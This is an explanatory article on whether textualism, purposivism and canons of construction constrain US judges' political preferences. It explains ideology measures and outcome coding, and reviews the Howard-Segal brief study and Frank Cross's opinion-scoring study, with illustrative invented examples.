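# Whether interpretive methodology constrains judges' ideological preferences

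## How a method of reading statutes could constrain a judge, and how to test it

Statutory interpretation means deciding how a legislature's law applies to a particular dispute. Legislators write in general terms and don't foresee every dispute, so their words often allow more than one reading. Judges in the United States usually say they choose between readings by following an interpretive method, a stated procedure for deciding what a legal text means, including which evidence counts. The two dominant methods are textualism and purposivism. Judges also have political preferences, and in many fields of law Republican presidents' appointees vote differently from Democratic presidents' appointees. Defenders of each method say it keeps those preferences in check. Political scientists and legal scholars have tested this claim by counting votes, comparing courts and running experiments, and researchers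 have begun to ask the same question about language models that apply written rules.

### One statute and two readings

Suppose Congress enacts a one-sentence statute: "An employer shall pay each employee for time spent putting on protective clothing that the employer requires." A worker in a meat plant sues for pay for the ten minutes she spends every evening taking the clothing off.

A textualist judge looks for the ordinary meaning that the enacted words had for readers. Brannon (2023) writes in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of Congress, that textualists ask what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the disputed words. In ordinary English, putting on an apron does not include taking it off, so the employer wins. A purposivist judge asks what a reasonable legislator was trying to achieve. Safety rules were taking up workers' unpaid time, and Congress wanted to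 stop that. The minutes spent taking off the apron in the evening are also unpaid, so the worker wins. Both judges accept that Congress makes the law and that their job is to carry out its will, but they disagree about which evidence best reveals it.

Textualists and purposivists also use much the same tools but weigh them differently. Canons of construction are rules of thumb for reading statutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) explains that lawyers sort them into two groups. Language canons are presumptions about grammar and word use. One is that a legislature that names one thing means to leave out the others, so "putting on" would exclude taking off. Substantive canons are presumptions for or against an outcome. If Congress had made it a crime to withhold the pay, a judge applying the rule of lenity would resolve a real ambiguity in favour of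 the accused employer. Legislative history is the body of committee reports, debates and drafts that Congress produces while it passes a statute. Suppose a committee wrote in its report on this bill that no worker should lose pay because of safety equipment. The purposivist treats the report as good evidence for the worker. The textualist gives it little or no weight, because Congress did not enact it.

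The plaintiff could instead be the plant's director, a highly paid man who bills the company for putting on a coat and a hard hat for his monthly tour. The committee report mentions only hourly workers, so a purposivist can rule against him, but a textualist who takes "each employee" seriously has to rule for him. The text that favoured the employer in the first suit now favours the employee. Dorf argues more generally, in *Does Textualism Have a Bias?*, that relying on the text helps the plaintiff when the defendant wants an exception that the statute lacks, and helps the defendant when the plaintiff wants a right that it lacks. He suspects that plaintiffs ask courts to fill gaps more often than defendants do, which would give textualism a mildly conservative tilt on average, but he concedes that this would be very difficult to test.

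Judges divide in the same way in real cases. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*, parents who had won a suit over their child's special education sought the fees of an education expert under an Act that allowed "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found the text unambiguous and ruled against them. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, relied on the legislative history and on the Act's aim of good public schooling for disabled children, and admitted that his reading was "linguistically the less natural". The case is a good illustration of the two methods, and the Congressional Research Service uses it as one in a 2018 edition of its guide. But an observer who knew only the two Justices' politics would also have guessed how each voted, since by the usual measures Alito is among the most conservative Justices since the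 1950s and Breyer is well to his left.

### The constraint hypothesis and its purposivist counterpart

The constraint hypothesis holds that following a given method reduces the influence of a judge's policy preferences on the outcome. Its best-known statement is in *Reading Law* (2012), by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner. Anita Krishnakumar, writing in the online review Jotwell, quotes their promise that textualism will "narrow the range of acceptable judicial decision-making" and "curb—even reverse" the habit of reading one's own policy preferences into authoritative texts. Scalia and Garner also criticize the use of legislative history, which they say "has something for everyone". Congress produces so many reports and speeches that a judge who may search all of them will find a sentence that supports the outcome he or she prefers.

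Judge Frank Easterbrook, whom Brannon quotes, explains the mechanism most clearly. He argues that statutes are "public documents, negotiated and approved by many parties", and that a judge should read the words as a skilled and objectively reasonable user of words would, rather than rely on her own reading. A liberal judge may want the meat-plant worker to be paid, but to rule for him as a textualist she has to maintain that reasonable speakers use "putting on" for undressing, and any colleague with a dictionary can contradict her. On this view, a question about purpose gives her more room, because her answer depends partly on what seems sensible to her, and that depends on her politics.

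Purposivists reply that evidence of purpose can constrain a judge more than the text alone. Where the words are open to more than one reading, a judge who considers only the text must rely on her own sense of English, and her preferences may influence her reading. Easterbrook himself complained that talk of plain meaning "just sweeps under the rug the process by which meaning is divined". A committee report gives the judge evidence that she did not write herself. Purposivists also accept that the text limits the judge. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, the mid-century scholars who gave the method its classic form, told judges to presume reasonable legislators with reasonable purposes unless the statute unmistakably showed the contrary.

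So the two camps agree on what constraint is but disagree about which evidence supplies it. Neither has to be right in every case. In the invented statute, "putting on" is clear, but "protective clothing" may or may not include a face mask. A committee report might settle that question when dictionaries do not. The dispute depends on how often the evidence a method admits supports only one reading, which has to be measured.

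There is also some reason to discount what advocates say about their own method. Re (2025) argues in *Legal Realignment* that legal camps favour discretion when in power and constraint when out of power, and he counts textualism among the views that the American right once championed and the left has begun to adopt. If he is right, a judge's enthusiasm for a constraining method comes partly from the politics that the method is supposed to restrain.

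### The attitudinal model

Under the attitudinal model, a theory from political science, Supreme Court Justices vote mainly according to their policy preferences. Segal and Spaeth (2002), in *Models of Decision Making*, a chapter of their book on the Court, argue for it by first criticizing the theory that Justices follow the legal materials. In the disputes that reach the Court, both sides usually have precedents to cite, and both claim the plain meaning of the law or the intent of its makers. If the materials can support either result, and nobody can reliably measure in advance which side they favor, then the theory is compatible with any vote and can't explain why Justices vote as they do. Segal and Spaeth explain the votes by the Justices' attitudes instead. In their account, William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was extremely conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was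 extremely liberal.

Attitudinalists argue that Justices are free to follow their ideological preferences because voters cannot remove them and no higher court can reverse them (Bartels 2009). Lower-court judges are less protected. According to Epstein, Martin and colleagues in *Ideology and the Study of Judicial Behavior*, very few political scientists think legal materials play no role. On most accounts in the field, judges pursue policy goals within limits set by text and precedent. That view is compatible with the constraint hypothesis, but the strong attitudinal model is not, at least for votes on the Supreme Court.

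Epstein and colleagues review an older study in which Spaeth counted the votes of Justice Felix Frankfurter, who was known for judicial restraint, the principle that courts should hesitate to strike down laws. In the first seven terms of the Warren Court, which began in 1953, Frankfurter voted to strike down 9% of the state regulations of labor before him and 69% of the state regulations of business. Restraint is a principle about when to overturn laws, so the count does not bear directly on how to read them, and the business regulations may have been legally weaker. Still, the design is useful because it holds the judge and his professed principle fixed while varying which side stands to gain.

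### How researchers measure a judge's politics

To repeat that exercise across many judges, a researcher needs a measure of each judge's politics. The simplest is the party of the appointing president. Two assistants working from the same list will always agree on it, but it has almost no other advantages. Presidents of the same party differ in ideology. Epstein and colleagues report that, on one measure of economic liberalism, Jimmy Carter was closer to Richard Nixon than to Lyndon Johnson. Presidents also choose judges for reasons other than ideology. Ronald Reagan, for example, chose Sandra Day O'Connor largely to appeal to women voters. In the lower courts, a home-state senator of the president's party often strongly influences the choice.

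Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover built a finer measure for the Supreme Court out of newspaper editorials that appeared between a Justice's nomination and confirmation. Segal, Epstein and colleagues name the four papers: the *Washington Post* and *New York Times* on the liberal side, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* on the conservative. Trained students marked each relevant paragraph as liberal (L), moderate (M) or conservative (C), and the score is

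(L − C) / (L + M + C).

A Justice whose editorials contain six liberal paragraphs, two moderate and two conservative scores 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, or 0.7 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, Scalia scores 0, Rehnquist as an associate Justice 0.045, and Marshall and William Brennan 1. The score's advantage is that the editors wrote before the Justice had voted on the Court. But editors care more about capital punishment than about tax, so the score predicts votes on civil liberties better than votes on taxation or federalism. It also stays fixed when a Justice's views change, as Harry Blackmun's did when he went from one of the Court's most conservative members to one of its most consistent civil libertarians.

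Martin-Quinn scores, which Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn estimate from the pattern of votes in each term, can track such a drift. They have no fixed limits but in practice run from about −6 (William O. Douglas, very liberal) to about +4 (Clarence Thomas, very conservative), and they show Brennan moving from −0.83 in the 1963 term to −2.82 in the 1983 term. Using the scores to explain the votes they are estimated from is circular. A researcher who calls Scalia conservative because he casts conservative votes learns nothing from finding that his conservatism predicts those votes. One way to avoid this is to estimate the scores without the cases under study, which Martin and Quinn say changes the scores very little. But the votes in the remaining cases might still reflect either ideology or a legal philosophy that happens to line up with it.

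If conservatives tend to be textualists for reasons of principle, a score built from judges' votes will mix method and politics, and no later calculation can separate them. Editorial scores or the party of the appointing president, though crude, are therefore safer for testing constraint. Cope offers another measure, legal experts' assessments of each judge, and reports that these can predict case outcomes better than political metrics.

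### Scoring the outcome, and the charge of bias

The researcher also needs a rule for the ideological direction of each outcome. Spaeth supplied one in the late 1980s with what is now the Supreme Court Database. According to the Database's own description, virtually all systematic analyses of the modern Court have relied on it. Its *Decision Direction* page lists the rules. In cases about unions and economic activity, an outcome is liberal if it favors the union, the consumer, the debtor or the injured person, or goes against the employer or business. In criminal cases, a liberal outcome favors the accused, and in federal tax cases it favors the government. The opposite outcomes are conservative. Under these rules, a win for the rich director on his claim for hard-hat time counts as liberal.

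Whether a decision counts as liberal or conservative can depend on which issue the coder assigns to it. In a 1974 case, the Court upheld a health inspector's warrantless entry onto a company's land to check its smoke. That result is conservative if the case is coded as search and seizure, but liberal if it is coded as pollution. Epstein and colleagues, who regard such cases as oddities, give another example, *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Court upheld longer sentences for offenders who pick victims by race. A coder can file that as a liberal decision on civil rights or a conservative one on free speech.

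Coders know which Court decided a case. In *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, Harvey and Woodruff (2013) found that, in a sample of generally comparable cases, the choice of issue code depended on who won and on the known preferences of the deciding Court, in the direction that makes a liberal Court look liberal and a conservative Court look conservative. They conclude that the direction variables overstate the effect of judicial preferences. This bias would distort a test of constraint if coders rely on their expectations mostly in unclear cases, and opinions in those cases use different interpretive tools. It would cancel out if it widens the measured gap between left and right by the same amount whatever tools the opinions use. A study limited to disputes between employers and employees leaves coders less to decide.

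### The ideology gap

With a score for judges and a direction for outcomes, the basic test takes a few lines of arithmetic. The ideology gap is the difference between conservative and liberal judges in how often they reach conservative outcomes. Take invented numbers. In cases where the opinion uses no textual tools, conservatives reach the conservative outcome 70% of the time and liberals 30%, a gap of 40 points. If textualism constrains, the gap should be smaller where the opinions do use textual tools. Write C for the conservatives' rate and L for the liberals', with 1 for cases with the tools and 0 for cases without. The quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

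(C₁ − L₁) − (C₀ − L₀).

A negative value suggests that the method constrains judges, zero suggests that it has no effect, and a positive value suggests that it gives them more room to follow their preferences. All the figures below are made up.

| Invented scenario | Conservatives' rate of conservative outcomes | Liberals' rate of conservative outcomes | Gap (points) | Change from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
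| No textual tools | 70% | 30% | 40 | |
| Textual tools constrain | 60% | 40% | 20 | −20 |
| Textual tools favour conservative results | 80% | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| Textual tools give more room | 80% | 20% | 60 | +20 |

The third scenario shows why the test needs both groups of judges. A researcher who looked only at liberals would see their share of conservative results rise from 30% to 40% and conclude that the method constrains judges, while one who looked only at conservatives would see a rise from 70% to 80% and conclude that it frees them to follow their preferences. Both groups have moved right by ten points, the sort of tilt that Dorf suspected, and the gap between them is unchanged. Under constraint in Dorf's sense, conservatives would sometimes reach liberal results that they would not otherwise have reached, and liberals would sometimes reach conservative ones. James Brudney and Lawrence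 Baum looked for this pattern in 660 labor and employment decisions and found no evidence of it for ordinary meaning.

Small samples make this test imprecise because its result is calculated from four uncertain percentages. With 200 votes behind each percentage, the margin of error on the result is about 13 points either way. Such a study could easily miss a real fall in the gap from 40 points to 30. Finding no significant change is therefore weaker evidence against constraint than it sounds, unless the study is large or the gap has widened.

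### What can go wrong with the comparison

A larger sample would not fix the worst problem, which is that judges choose which interpretive tools to use. Suppose judges vote on politics alone, so that out of every 100 cases a conservative reaches 70 conservative results and 30 liberal ones, and a liberal does the reverse. Each judge cites the text in half of the opinions that reach a result he likes, but in only a fifth of those that go against his politics. The conservative then writes 41 textual opinions, of which 35, or 85%, are conservative, and 59 others, of which 59% are conservative. The liberal's figures are the mirror image, so the gap between their rates of conservative results is 71 percentage points in textual opinions and 19 in the rest. Textualism would seem to make judges more ideological, even though it had no effect on their votes.

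The opposite habit produces the opposite error. Suppose judges cite the text mainly when they reach a result they dislike, to show that they had no choice, and otherwise write about purpose and fairness. The votes are the same as before, but the gap disappears in textual opinions and is 58 points in the others. A careless reader would report that reading the text strongly constrains judges.

Textualism still leaves judges many choices. *Textualism's Defining Moment*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, identifies at least twelve categories of analytical choice that textualists face in hard cases and for which the theory currently has no clear answer. Canons also conflict. Under one, a phrase at the end of a list modifies only the last item, while under another it modifies every item. Judges may also abandon the method altogether. Dorf argues that Scalia set aside his own textualism in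 his dissent in *King v. Burwell*. Justice Elena Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", but in a 2022 dissent she wrote that the Court "is textualist only when being so suits it".

Textual tools can also appear to constrain judges because judges use them more often in easy cases, which judges of every persuasion tend to decide alike. Suppose the ideological gap is 10 points in easy cases and 50 in hard ones, with or without textual tools, and that the two kinds are equally common. If judges rest 80% of the easy cases on the text, because there the text is enough, but only 20% of the hard ones, the gap will be 18 points with textual tools and 42 without, even though the tools had no effect. *Leatherman v. Tarrant County*, one of Dorf's examples, shows how hard it is in practice to tell whether the text constrained a judge or the case was just easy. Rehnquist, about as conservative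 a Justice as the scores record, wrote for a unanimous Court that civil rights plaintiffs suing a local government need not meet a stiffer pleading standard, because the federal rule on pleadings contains none. He followed the text to a liberal result, but it may also have been an easy case that would have come out the same way under any method.

Researchers could compare cases of equal difficulty, but the most convenient sign of difficulty is whether any Justice dissented, and the interpretive method may itself affect dissent. If textualism led the Justices to agree more often, a researcher who excluded unanimous decisions as easy would discard the evidence of that effect.

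The Supreme Court's control over its own docket has the opposite effect and hides constraint that exists. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model*, cases reach the modern Court almost by definition only when there is substantial legal ambiguity. If a thousand disputes arose under the protective clothing law, the text would be plain in most of them, and the company would pay or the worker's lawyer would tell her to drop the matter without a judge hearing it. Lower courts would agree on most of the others. The few that reached the Supreme Court would do so because the text had failed to settle them. A study of those few cases can show that textual tools do not unite the Justices on such questions, but not how many questions the text settled earlier. The Justices also choose cases with the outcome in mind. Epstein and colleagues describe evidence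 that Justices sometimes refuse a case they would like to reverse because they expect to lose it.

The limited evidence from lower courts is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. The correlation between judges' ideology scores and the share of their votes that are liberal is .79 for the Supreme Court and .39 for the federal appeals courts, which hear many routine appeals. Part of the difference may come from bad measurement. An appeals judge is given the score of a home-state senator when that senator belongs to the president's party, so Richard Posner has the score of Charles Percy, a moderate senator who had opposed his nomination. Fear of reversal probably accounts for some of the difference too, but it constrains judges through the authority of higher courts rather than through a method of reading statutes.

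### Votes and written reasons

Justices vote in private conference soon after they hear a case, and the opinion comes weeks or months later. A method can therefore change the vote itself or just the reasons given for it. The vote changes if, for example, a conservative judge who would otherwise have ruled against the director rules for him because of the words "each employee". If a judge reaches the same result but cites a dictionary where he would once have cited the committee report, the method has changed just the reasons. Only a changed vote counts as constraint under Scalia and Garner's hypothesis.

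Opinions alone seldom show whether a method changed a judge's vote or only the reasoning given for it. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), a dispute over who may serve as an acting federal officer, Chief Justice John Roberts began with the text and held the appointment unlawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, also began with the text, applied two language canons, and reached the opposite conclusion. A generation earlier, her dissent might have opened with the committee reports, but the opinions don't show whether she or Roberts would have voted differently then.

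To test whether a method constrains judges, researchers need situations in which someone other than the judge chose the method. An experimenter can give two groups the same statute and facts, and tell one group to consult the committee report and the other to ignore it. A higher court can also impose a rule of interpretation on judges who would not have picked it. The experiment lacks the real stakes, colleagues and months of argument of an actual case, and the effect of a higher court's rule is hard to separate from other changes in the same years. Both approaches still avoid the worst problem with simply comparing decisions that use different methods, which is that judges may have picked the method after seeing the result it would give.

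A method that changed only the Justices' reasons, and not their votes, would still matter because lower courts have to work from the Justices' written opinions. Suppose the Court rejects the meat-plant worker's claim because "putting on" does not mean taking off. A trial judge interpreting the same phrase in a different law would then have an answer, whatever the Justices' motives. If the Court had instead rejected the claim because Congress meant to spare small firms the cost, that judge would look at the size of the company.

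## Do Justices' votes follow their stated methods? Howard and Segal, and Frank Cross

Justices write their opinions after they vote, so the best evidence of whether a law's text affected a vote comes from before the vote. In *An Original Look at Originalism* (2002), Howard and Segal used the briefs, the written arguments that each side files before the Court hears a case. Frank Cross, a law professor at the University of Texas, later scored the opinions themselves. Neither project found that text or method did much to offset the Justices' politics, though each has a weakness that could hide a real effect.

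### Arguments from text and intent in the parties' briefs

Originalism is the view that judges should follow a legal text's original meaning or its framers' intent. Scholars had credited several Justices with following it, sometimes because of votes that seemed to go against their politics. Justice Hugo Black, for example, voted to uphold a Connecticut birth control law. Howard and Segal accept that such votes are hard to explain by policy preference, but they think every example has countless counterexamples, so they counted votes instead of relying on examples.

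They read all the briefs on the merits from eight Supreme Court terms (1979, 1980, 1985, 1986 and 1991 to 1994). That gave them 895 cases, on the Constitution as well as on statutes, and the votes of 16 Justices. They gave each case a text score from the petitioner's point of view, the petitioner being the party that lost below and asked the Court to hear the case:

- +2 if only the petitioner claimed that the plain meaning supported its side, and the respondent did not dispute this
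- +1 if the respondent disputed the claim but made no such claim of its own
- 0 if neither side, or both sides, claimed the plain meaning
- −1 and −2 for the same claims by the respondent

Suppose the meat-plant worker argued before the Court that the plain language of the law covered her. Howard and Segal would score her +2 if the company ignored the argument, +1 if it denied it, and 0 if it argued that the plain language supported its own side. They reason that a party with a plausible argument from the text will usually make it, and that the other side will usually point out a bad one. They scored arguments from intent on the same scale, counting legislative history as well as the intent of the Constitution's framers.

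Petitioners claimed that the text supported them in 191 cases and respondents in 136, including 36 cases where both did. So only one side claimed the text in 255 cases, a little over a quarter of the total. At least one side made a claim about intent in 450 cases, and both sides did in 179, so these claims were more common and cancelled out far more often. Scalia's complaint that legislative history has something for everyone seems to hold at least for the lawyers who argue from it.

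### Which Justices came closest to following the text

Howard and Segal's first test copies the one that Spaeth had used on Frankfurter, who upheld 88% of the federal labor board's anti-union decisions and 29% of its pro-union ones. When only one side makes a textual argument, a Justice who follows the text should usually support that side, whether it is liberal or conservative. Only three Justices did so more than half the time for both liberal and conservative claimants. Anthony Kennedy supported conservative claimants 54% of the time and liberal ones 53%, Potter Stewart 66% and 51%, and Byron White 60% and 53%. No Justice passed the same test for arguments about intent.

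Kennedy, Stewart and White therefore came closest by Howard and Segal's standard, but the standard favors moderates. A Justice who voted by coin toss would almost pass, while a firm conservative who was sometimes persuaded by textual arguments would fail. A more informative measure is how much a Justice's votes changed depending on which side made the textual argument. This can be calculated from Howard and Segal's percentages, because a Justice who supports the liberal side 45% of the time supports the conservative side the other 55%. The table omits Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who each sat in fewer than 40 of these cases.

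| Justice | Conservative votes when the conservative side claimed the text | Conservative votes when the liberal side claimed the text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 74.0% | 56.9% | 17.1 |
| Stewart | 66.0% | 49.0% | 17.0 |
| White | 60.0% | 46.7% | 13.3 |
| Blackmun | 44.8% | 36.6% | 8.2 |
| Thomas | 60.6% | 52.4% | 8.2 |
| Kennedy | 54.3% | 46.8% | 7.5 |
| Brennan | 27.6% | 23.7% | 3.9 |
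| Rehnquist | 73.0% | 71.3% | 1.7 |
| Marshall | 22.9% | 22.0% | 0.9 |
| Souter | 40.0% | 40.4% | −0.4 |
| Scalia | 54.2% | 54.7% | −0.5 |
| Powell | 63.5% | 64.2% | −0.7 |
| Stevens | 40.5% | 43.0% | −2.5 |
| O'Connor | 52.2% | 61.2% | −9.0 |

Warren Burger, who fails Howard and Segal's test, shifted his votes as much as Stewart did. Scalia, the Court's best-known textualist, voted for the conservative side about 54% of the time, whichever side claimed the text supported it. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even for Rehnquist, who decided more than 120 cases of each sort, chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 points. The larger differences may also be inflated, because petitioners made 155 of the 255 one-sided claims and the Court tends to rule for petitioners anyway.

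Howard and Segal also found that Scalia and Clarence Thomas voted less conservatively in cases involving textual claims. Both supported liberal parties more often when those parties made a textual claim than when they did not, and supported conservative parties with such a claim less often than conservative parties in general. This pattern would be expected if text constrained their votes, but also if those cases mattered less politically. Howard and Segal had not predicted it. They say that if they had, it would have been significant at the usual 5% level for Thomas but only at the weaker 10% level for Scalia and Burger, and that it needs testing on new data.

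### Votes once ideology is counted

Howard and Segal then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here a vote for the petitioner. They ran it for each Justice with only the text and intent scores as factors. Only Burger's text coefficient was significant, at 0.18 with a standard error of 0.10. It implies that he voted for the petitioner 52% of the time when the respondent had an undisputed claim to the text, and 69% of the time when the petitioner had one.

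When Howard and Segal added the petitioner's ideological side to the model, Burger's coefficient barely changed (0.17) but was no longer statistically significant, and no other Justice had a significant coefficient for text or intent. The petitioner's side had a large effect. With the legal arguments held equal, Scalia's probability of supporting a petitioner was 0.69 when the petitioner took the conservative side and 0.44 when the petitioner took the liberal side. Thomas's probabilities were 0.73 and 0.40, and Brennan's were 0.26 and 0.74.

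The last model pools 7,850 votes and adds each Justice's Segal-Cover score, the measure built from newspaper editorials. The estimated log-odds of a vote for the petitioner are

0.05 + 0.03T − 0.02I + 0.34P − 0.75J + 1.30(P × J).

T and I are the text and intent scores, P is 1 for a liberal petitioner and 0 for a conservative one, and J runs from −1 for the most conservative Justice to +1 for the most liberal. When neither side has an advantage on text or intent, a Justice at −1 supports a conservative petitioner 69% of the time and a liberal one 46% of the time. A Justice at +1 supports a conservative petitioner 33% of the time and a liberal one 72% of the time. Moving the text score all the way from −2 to +2 changes these figures by only about three points.

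The text coefficient's standard error is also 0.03, so an effect of about nine points would still fit the data. A larger one might too, since the nine votes in a case are not independent. Nine points is still well short of the 26 to 36 points that separate the most conservative and most liberal Justices when they face the same petitioner. Howard and Segal conclude that intent has no impact on the votes and text has little.

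### What the briefs can't show

A textualist decides whether the words support a party, whatever the party's lawyer claims. If lawyers often make weak claims about the text, a Justice who reads every statute faithfully will reject many of them, and the text coefficient will be near zero even though the text decided every vote.

Some of the coding choices make this worse. A brief that says only "rules of statutory construction favor petitioner" counts as making no textual claim, although textualists rely heavily on the language canons. About a quarter of the cases had ambiguous wording, and Howard and Segal usually coded those as containing no reference to text or intent. The intent score also combines framers' intent, which originalists care about, with legislative history, which textualists say they ignore. A Justice who followed Scalia's stated method should not respond to much of what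 the score measures. Scalia's intent coefficient was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.11, so the data can't show whether he was following that method or was indifferent to legal argument of any kind.

Howard and Segal anticipated several of these objections. They admit that they cannot tell how central or strong an argument was in a brief, but reply that its presence gave a Justice the chance to vote on that ground and that uneven lawyering should not bias the results. They don't think originalism favors conservative parties, and they saw few systematic differences in which side made such arguments. When they excluded the cases in which neither party argued from text or intent, the legal coefficients hardly changed.

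Some scholars object that no neutral measure of text or intent is possible. Howard and Segal reply that, if so, nobody can test the claim that Justices follow the text either. This is a fair reply to anyone who asserts that Scalia was a faithful originalist, but it doesn't make briefs a good measure of text or intent. They also allow that Justices may sincerely believe they are following the law, since people easily convince themselves of what they want to be true. In that case the Justices wouldn't be acting in bad faith, but their method wouldn't be constraining them.

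### How Cross scored the opinions

Cross (2007), in *The Significance of Statutory Interpretive Methodologies*, measured each Justice's method by the opinions that Justice joined. He took more than 120 statutory cases from 1994 to 2002, when the same nine Justices sat together, and treated each Justice's vote as one observation, which gave him over a thousand. He checked each opinion for a list of interpretive tools, such as dictionaries and committee reports. Every Justice who joined the opinion received 1 for a tool that it used, 0 for a tool that it did not mention and −1 for a tool that it rejected. The −1 score matters because earlier researchers had risked counting a rejection of legislative history as a use of it, and over a quarter of the Justices' opinions contained such a rejection.

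Cross combined the items into four scores. The textualism score counts explicit references to textualism, the plain meaning rule, dictionaries, the common understanding of words, and the whole act rule, under which a judge reads each phrase in light of the whole statute. The legislative intent score counts legislative history, findings that the text is ambiguous, and arguments from Congress's later inaction or re-enactment of a law. The canons score counts language and substantive canons. The pragmatism score has only two items, the doctrine against absurd results and deference to the executive branch. A Justice who joined an opinion that used the plain meaning rule and the whole act rule would score 2 on textualism for that case.

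The table gives each Justice's average on three of the scores, along with two voting rates that Cross compares.

| Justice | Textualism | Legislative intent | Pragmatism | Conservative votes in civil liberties cases | Conservative votes when relying on plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 71.6% | 71.4% |
| Thomas | 1.44 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Rehnquist | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 78.2% | 68.9% |
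| O'Connor | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 64.3% | 76.5% |
| Kennedy | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Ginsburg | 1.21 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 35.4% | 39.8% |
| Souter | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Stevens | 1.09 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 35.5% | 27.4% |
| Breyer | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 39.8% | 39.6% |

All nine Justices relied heavily on text, and their highest and lowest textualism scores were only 0.39 apart. They differed much more over legislative intent, where John Paul Stevens scored three times as high as Scalia. Their scores for canons were all between 0.02 and 0.04. Every Justice had a positive average on every method. Scalia's average for legislative intent was positive partly because he joined a few opinions that used legislative history, though he wrote none in the sample.

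Use of one method did not reduce use of another. The coefficient linking textualism to legislative intent was −0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cross calls the Court pluralist. If he is right, neither he nor Howard and Segal observed a Justice bound by a single method, which is the situation Scalia and Garner's claim is about.

The order of the Justices in the table also nearly matches their political order, with the five conservatives on top. Cross thinks this raises at least the possibility of insincerity. Scalia and Thomas might have opposed legislative history because it tended to support liberal results.

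### Agreement and plain meaning

If a method constrains, Justices with different politics should agree more often when they use it. Cross tested this by relating the four scores to the share of Justices in the majority. He kept the unanimous cases, about 40% of the sample, so the test could have detected a method that produced agreement. The coefficients were 0.010 for textualism, −0.019 for legislative intent and 0.032 for canons, none of them close to significant. Only pragmatism had a significant effect, with a coefficient of 0.095 and a t-value of 3.0 (the usual threshold is about 2).

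Cross warns that pragmatism may be of little use in the close cases that split the Court 5–4. Counting the size of the majority once for each Justice, when it is a single fact about the case, also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With one observation per case, the t-value would probably be nearer 1. This objection does not undermine the null result for textualism, which was already far from significant.

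Cross then tested whether the plain meaning rule, on which textualism most depends, constrains the Justices' votes. He followed an approach that Farnsworth (2005), in *Signatures of Ideology*, had used on criminal cases, where the policy stakes are similar whether the dispute is about a statute or the Constitution. Cross compared each Justice's rate of conservative votes in constitutional civil liberties cases with the same Justice's rate when relying on plain meaning. The two rates were nearly identical for Scalia, Kennedy, Breyer and Thomas. On a simple average, the five conservatives voted conservatively 70% of the time in civil liberties cases and the four liberals 37%. When they relied on plain meaning, the figures were 71% and 38%, so the ideology gap was 33 points in both.

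Farnsworth points out that a Justice's ideas about interpretation may happen to produce results that one side likes. This could explain why textualists generally vote conservatively. It explains Cross's result less well, because the liberals also relied on plain meaning in the same set of cases, and the gap between liberal and conservative votes was no narrower.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Each Justice relied on the rule in only 21 to 29 cases, so each percentage has a margin of error of almost 20 points. Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. Kennedy's 63.3% of 21 cases would be 13.3 votes, a fraction Cross does not explain. Civil liberties cases are also an odd baseline for statutory disputes that may concern bankruptcy or pensions. In a footnote, Cross makes a better comparison between plain meaning cases and the other statutory cases in his sample, and only O'Connor's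 rate differed significantly. He also cites a regression in his working paper, *The Theory and Practice of Statutory Interpretation in the Supreme Court* (2004), in which greater reliance on textualism did not move decisions away from the Justices' general preferences.

Cross's *The Theory and Practice of Statutory Interpretation* (2009) examines the Rehnquist Court Justices' use of interpretive methods in chapter 6 and ideology in chapter 7. *How Justices Read Statutes* (2010), a post on a California appellate law blog, quotes Anita Krishnakumar's review of the book. According to the review, Cross concludes that using textualist tools "does not seem to have any constraining effect on ideological judging". A Justice's likelihood of reaching a liberal or conservative result through plain meaning tracked that Justice's overall ideology rather closely. Krishnakumar called the result counter-intuitive.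 The book and the essay cover much the same Justices, so the book adds less evidence than an independent study would.

### Reasons written after the vote

Cross acknowledges that Justices may choose the interpretive tools they cite to defend a result they have already reached. He calls this the "kitchen sink" theory of argument, in which a Justice cites everything that supports the outcome. If the theory is true, he says, the Justices care more about outcomes than about methods. He also says his data can't show whether a Justice who moves between methods is choosing the best tool for each case or the one that gives the result the Justice prefers.

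This limits what we can infer from the equal gaps. Selective citation would widen the gap in plain meaning cases and constraint would narrow it, so Cross would find no change if neither occurred or if the two roughly cancelled out. Howard and Segal's briefs avoid this problem because lawyers wrote them before the vote, but briefs reveal less about how the Justices themselves read the law. Two such different measures both failed to find a sizeable effect of text, which is some evidence against one, but the measures are too weak for this to be good evidence that text has no effect.

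Cross also examined whether the written reasons matter to later courts, and found that they may. Later courts cited more textualist opinions more often, and the increase was larger for negative citations, in which a court declines to follow or extend the decision. By his estimate, each extra point of textualism came with 14.6% more negative citations. Scalia had defended textualism partly on the ground that it gives lower courts clear rules, but Cross suggests that textualist opinions may be less clear and lead to more litigation over what they mean. He cautions that the higher citation counts may simply reflect this extra litigation. Like the test of agreement, the estimate counts each case once per Justice, so it is probably less certain than his t-value of 4.6 implies.

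## Canons of construction: neutral rules or means to a preferred result

Cross's scores for canons were too low, and too similar across all nine Justices, to show much about whether canons constrain anyone. Defenders of canons treat them as neutral rules that a judge applies no matter who benefits. Two more detailed studies reached different conclusions about this. James Brudney, a law professor, and Corey Ditslear, a political scientist, found little sign of such neutrality in decisions about the workplace. But Krishnakumar, who reviewed Cross's book, later studied the Court's whole statutory docket and found conservative Justices using substantive canons for liberal results about half the time.

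### Canons in 34 years of workplace law

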